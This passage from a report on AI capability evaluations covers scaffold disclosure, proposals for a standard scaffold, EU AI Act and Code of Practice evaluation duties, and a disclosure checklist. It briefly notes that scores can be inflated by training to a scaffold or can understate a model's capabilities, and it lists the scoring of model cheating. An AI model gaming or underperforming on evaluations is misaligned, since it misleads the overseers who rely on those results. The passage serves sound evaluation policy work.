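Disclosure lets readers reject a bad comparison but not correct it. A reader who learns that model A ran in Claude Code and model B in a bare ReAct loop still can't tell how B would have done in Claude Code. Publishing every detail of a scaffold used in cyber evaluations might also help attackers, so an evaluator may have reason to share some details only with a regulator or another trusted tester.

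Zhu and colleagues go further and propose standardising the set-up. Each benchmark would keep its own tasks and tools, but all would share one way of calling the model, storing its history, interpreting its tool calls and resetting the environment. The specification would have numbered versions and be revised through a public process. Evaluators would not directly compare scores from different versions, so those tracking progress over many years would have to rerun older models after each revision.

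The main objection to a standard scaffold is that it favours the models that suit it. Zhu and colleagues reject commercial products as standards for this reason and recommend smolagents, an open toolkit, as a neutral starting point. But HAL built its general-purpose scaffold on smolagents, and switching to that scaffold reduced o4-mini's performance on software repair more than GPT-5's. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* accepts shared scaffolds as one valid approach, but concedes that any standard contains design choices that interact with the models.

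Publishing a standard scaffold could make this worse over time. Developers who want high scores can train their models in it, and the scores will rise even if the models improve nowhere else. In a dangerous-capability test, a developer may prefer a low score and so have no reason to train for the scaffold. A standard scaffold is therefore safest as one of at least two in a crossed design. ARC Prize takes a step in this direction by publishing two scores for GPT-6 Astra.

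### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but it does not specify a scaffold or a token budget. According to the European Commission, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so falls under this requirement, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

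The Code of Practice adds some detail to the Act's duty to evaluate. Signing it is voluntary, and developers that don't sign may show that they comply with the Act in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, which dates enforcement from 2 August 2026. Evaluation is required by law, but the provisions below are commitments made by the developers that sign.

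| Subject | Operative words of the Code | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | "minimise the risk of under-elicitation" | Which techniques count as state of the art |
| Attackers | "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" | Which attackers, and how skilled |
| Compute | "adequate compute budgets" | Any figure in tokens, money or hours |
| Access | the version "with the fewest safety mitigations implemented" | When this access is appropriate |
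| Time | "at least 20 business days" | Which risks and methods need more or less |

The Code's wording on attackers in effect calls for a best-effort test within an attacker's budget. The Code also tells signatories to test the model the way people will use it, for instance with equivalent scaffolding and tools. A developer that sells its model inside a coding product therefore can't rely only on a test in a plain ReAct loop. The compute budget has to allow for long runs, parallel runs and reruns, and the engineering budget has to allow for finding software faults and refusals that lower the score.

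Under one provision of the Code, a signatory may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model if, among other conditions, the new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, "within a negligible margin of error". Such a model does not need an independent external evaluation. If the test protocol suits the new model badly, its score could understate its capabilities and help it qualify. To guard against this, the Code requires a wide safety margin for measurement error and applies its general evaluation standards to these benchmarks. A margin based only on sampling error would not account for bias against the new model.

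Developers must give external evaluators adequate access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues note that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without saying what that means in practice. Its glossary allows best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, which they match to black-box, grey-box and white-box access. Evaluators with black-box access can't fine-tune the model, although the Code lists fine-tuning as an example of state-of-the-art elicitation. Under this reading, a developer could give evaluators access that counts as appropriate but is too limited for some of the elicitation expected under the Code.

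Signatories to the Code must give the EU's AI Office their full report on a model by the time they release it, with a grace period in some cases. They have to publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks. They must also update the report if extra tools or more inference compute materially change what the model can do and undermine the case for releasing it. A result obtained with 2 million tokens may therefore need revision once customers routinely use 50 million.

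### Voluntary standards and company policies

Outside the EU Code, most guidance on these points is voluntary, including NIST's January 2026 guidance on automated benchmark evaluations. Charnock and colleagues also describe AEF-1, a standard for external evaluations under which evaluators should have "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". Like the Code, AEF-1 leaves the evaluator and the developer to agree on what is sufficient.

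STREAM is a reporting standard for benchmark tests of chemical and biological risk. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies it to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of that spring. Each report included useful details that the other two left out, which makes it hard to compare the three models' tests point by point. STREAM also has a narrower scope than this report, because comparing models on cyber tasks requires details of scaffolds, memory and machines that comparing them on biology questions may not.

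Developers' safety frameworks are company policies that the companies can change. Google DeepMind's elicitation target is based on the effort of a motivated bad actor and is close to the Code's, but not every developer's policy accounts for attackers' effort.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists eight developers' reported practices alongside the Code's clause on elicitation. The practices include flexible token limits in cyber tests and pass@5 results in tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both can bring out more of a model's ability. But a pass@5 score is not comparable with another company's score from a single attempt, and results under a flexible limit can be compared fairly only if the report states how many tokens each model used.

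### What a report must disclose

For a reader to judge whether a comparison of two models is fair, the report needs to give the following for each model:

- the exact version, the host, the reasoning effort and the safeguards that were switched off
- the scaffold and its version, the prompts, and how it handles old messages and hidden reasoning
- the tools, internet access, memory, processors and time limits
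- the token cap, which tokens count towards it, the tokens and money actually used, and the share of runs that reached a limit
- the number of tasks and runs, the feedback during a run, and the scoring of refusals, cheating and infrastructure failures
- the staff time, the number of protocols tried, the stopping rule, and which tasks the evaluator used for development
- the score under every protocol tried, with an interval for the difference between the models
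- any access, information or time that the evaluator had for one model but not the other
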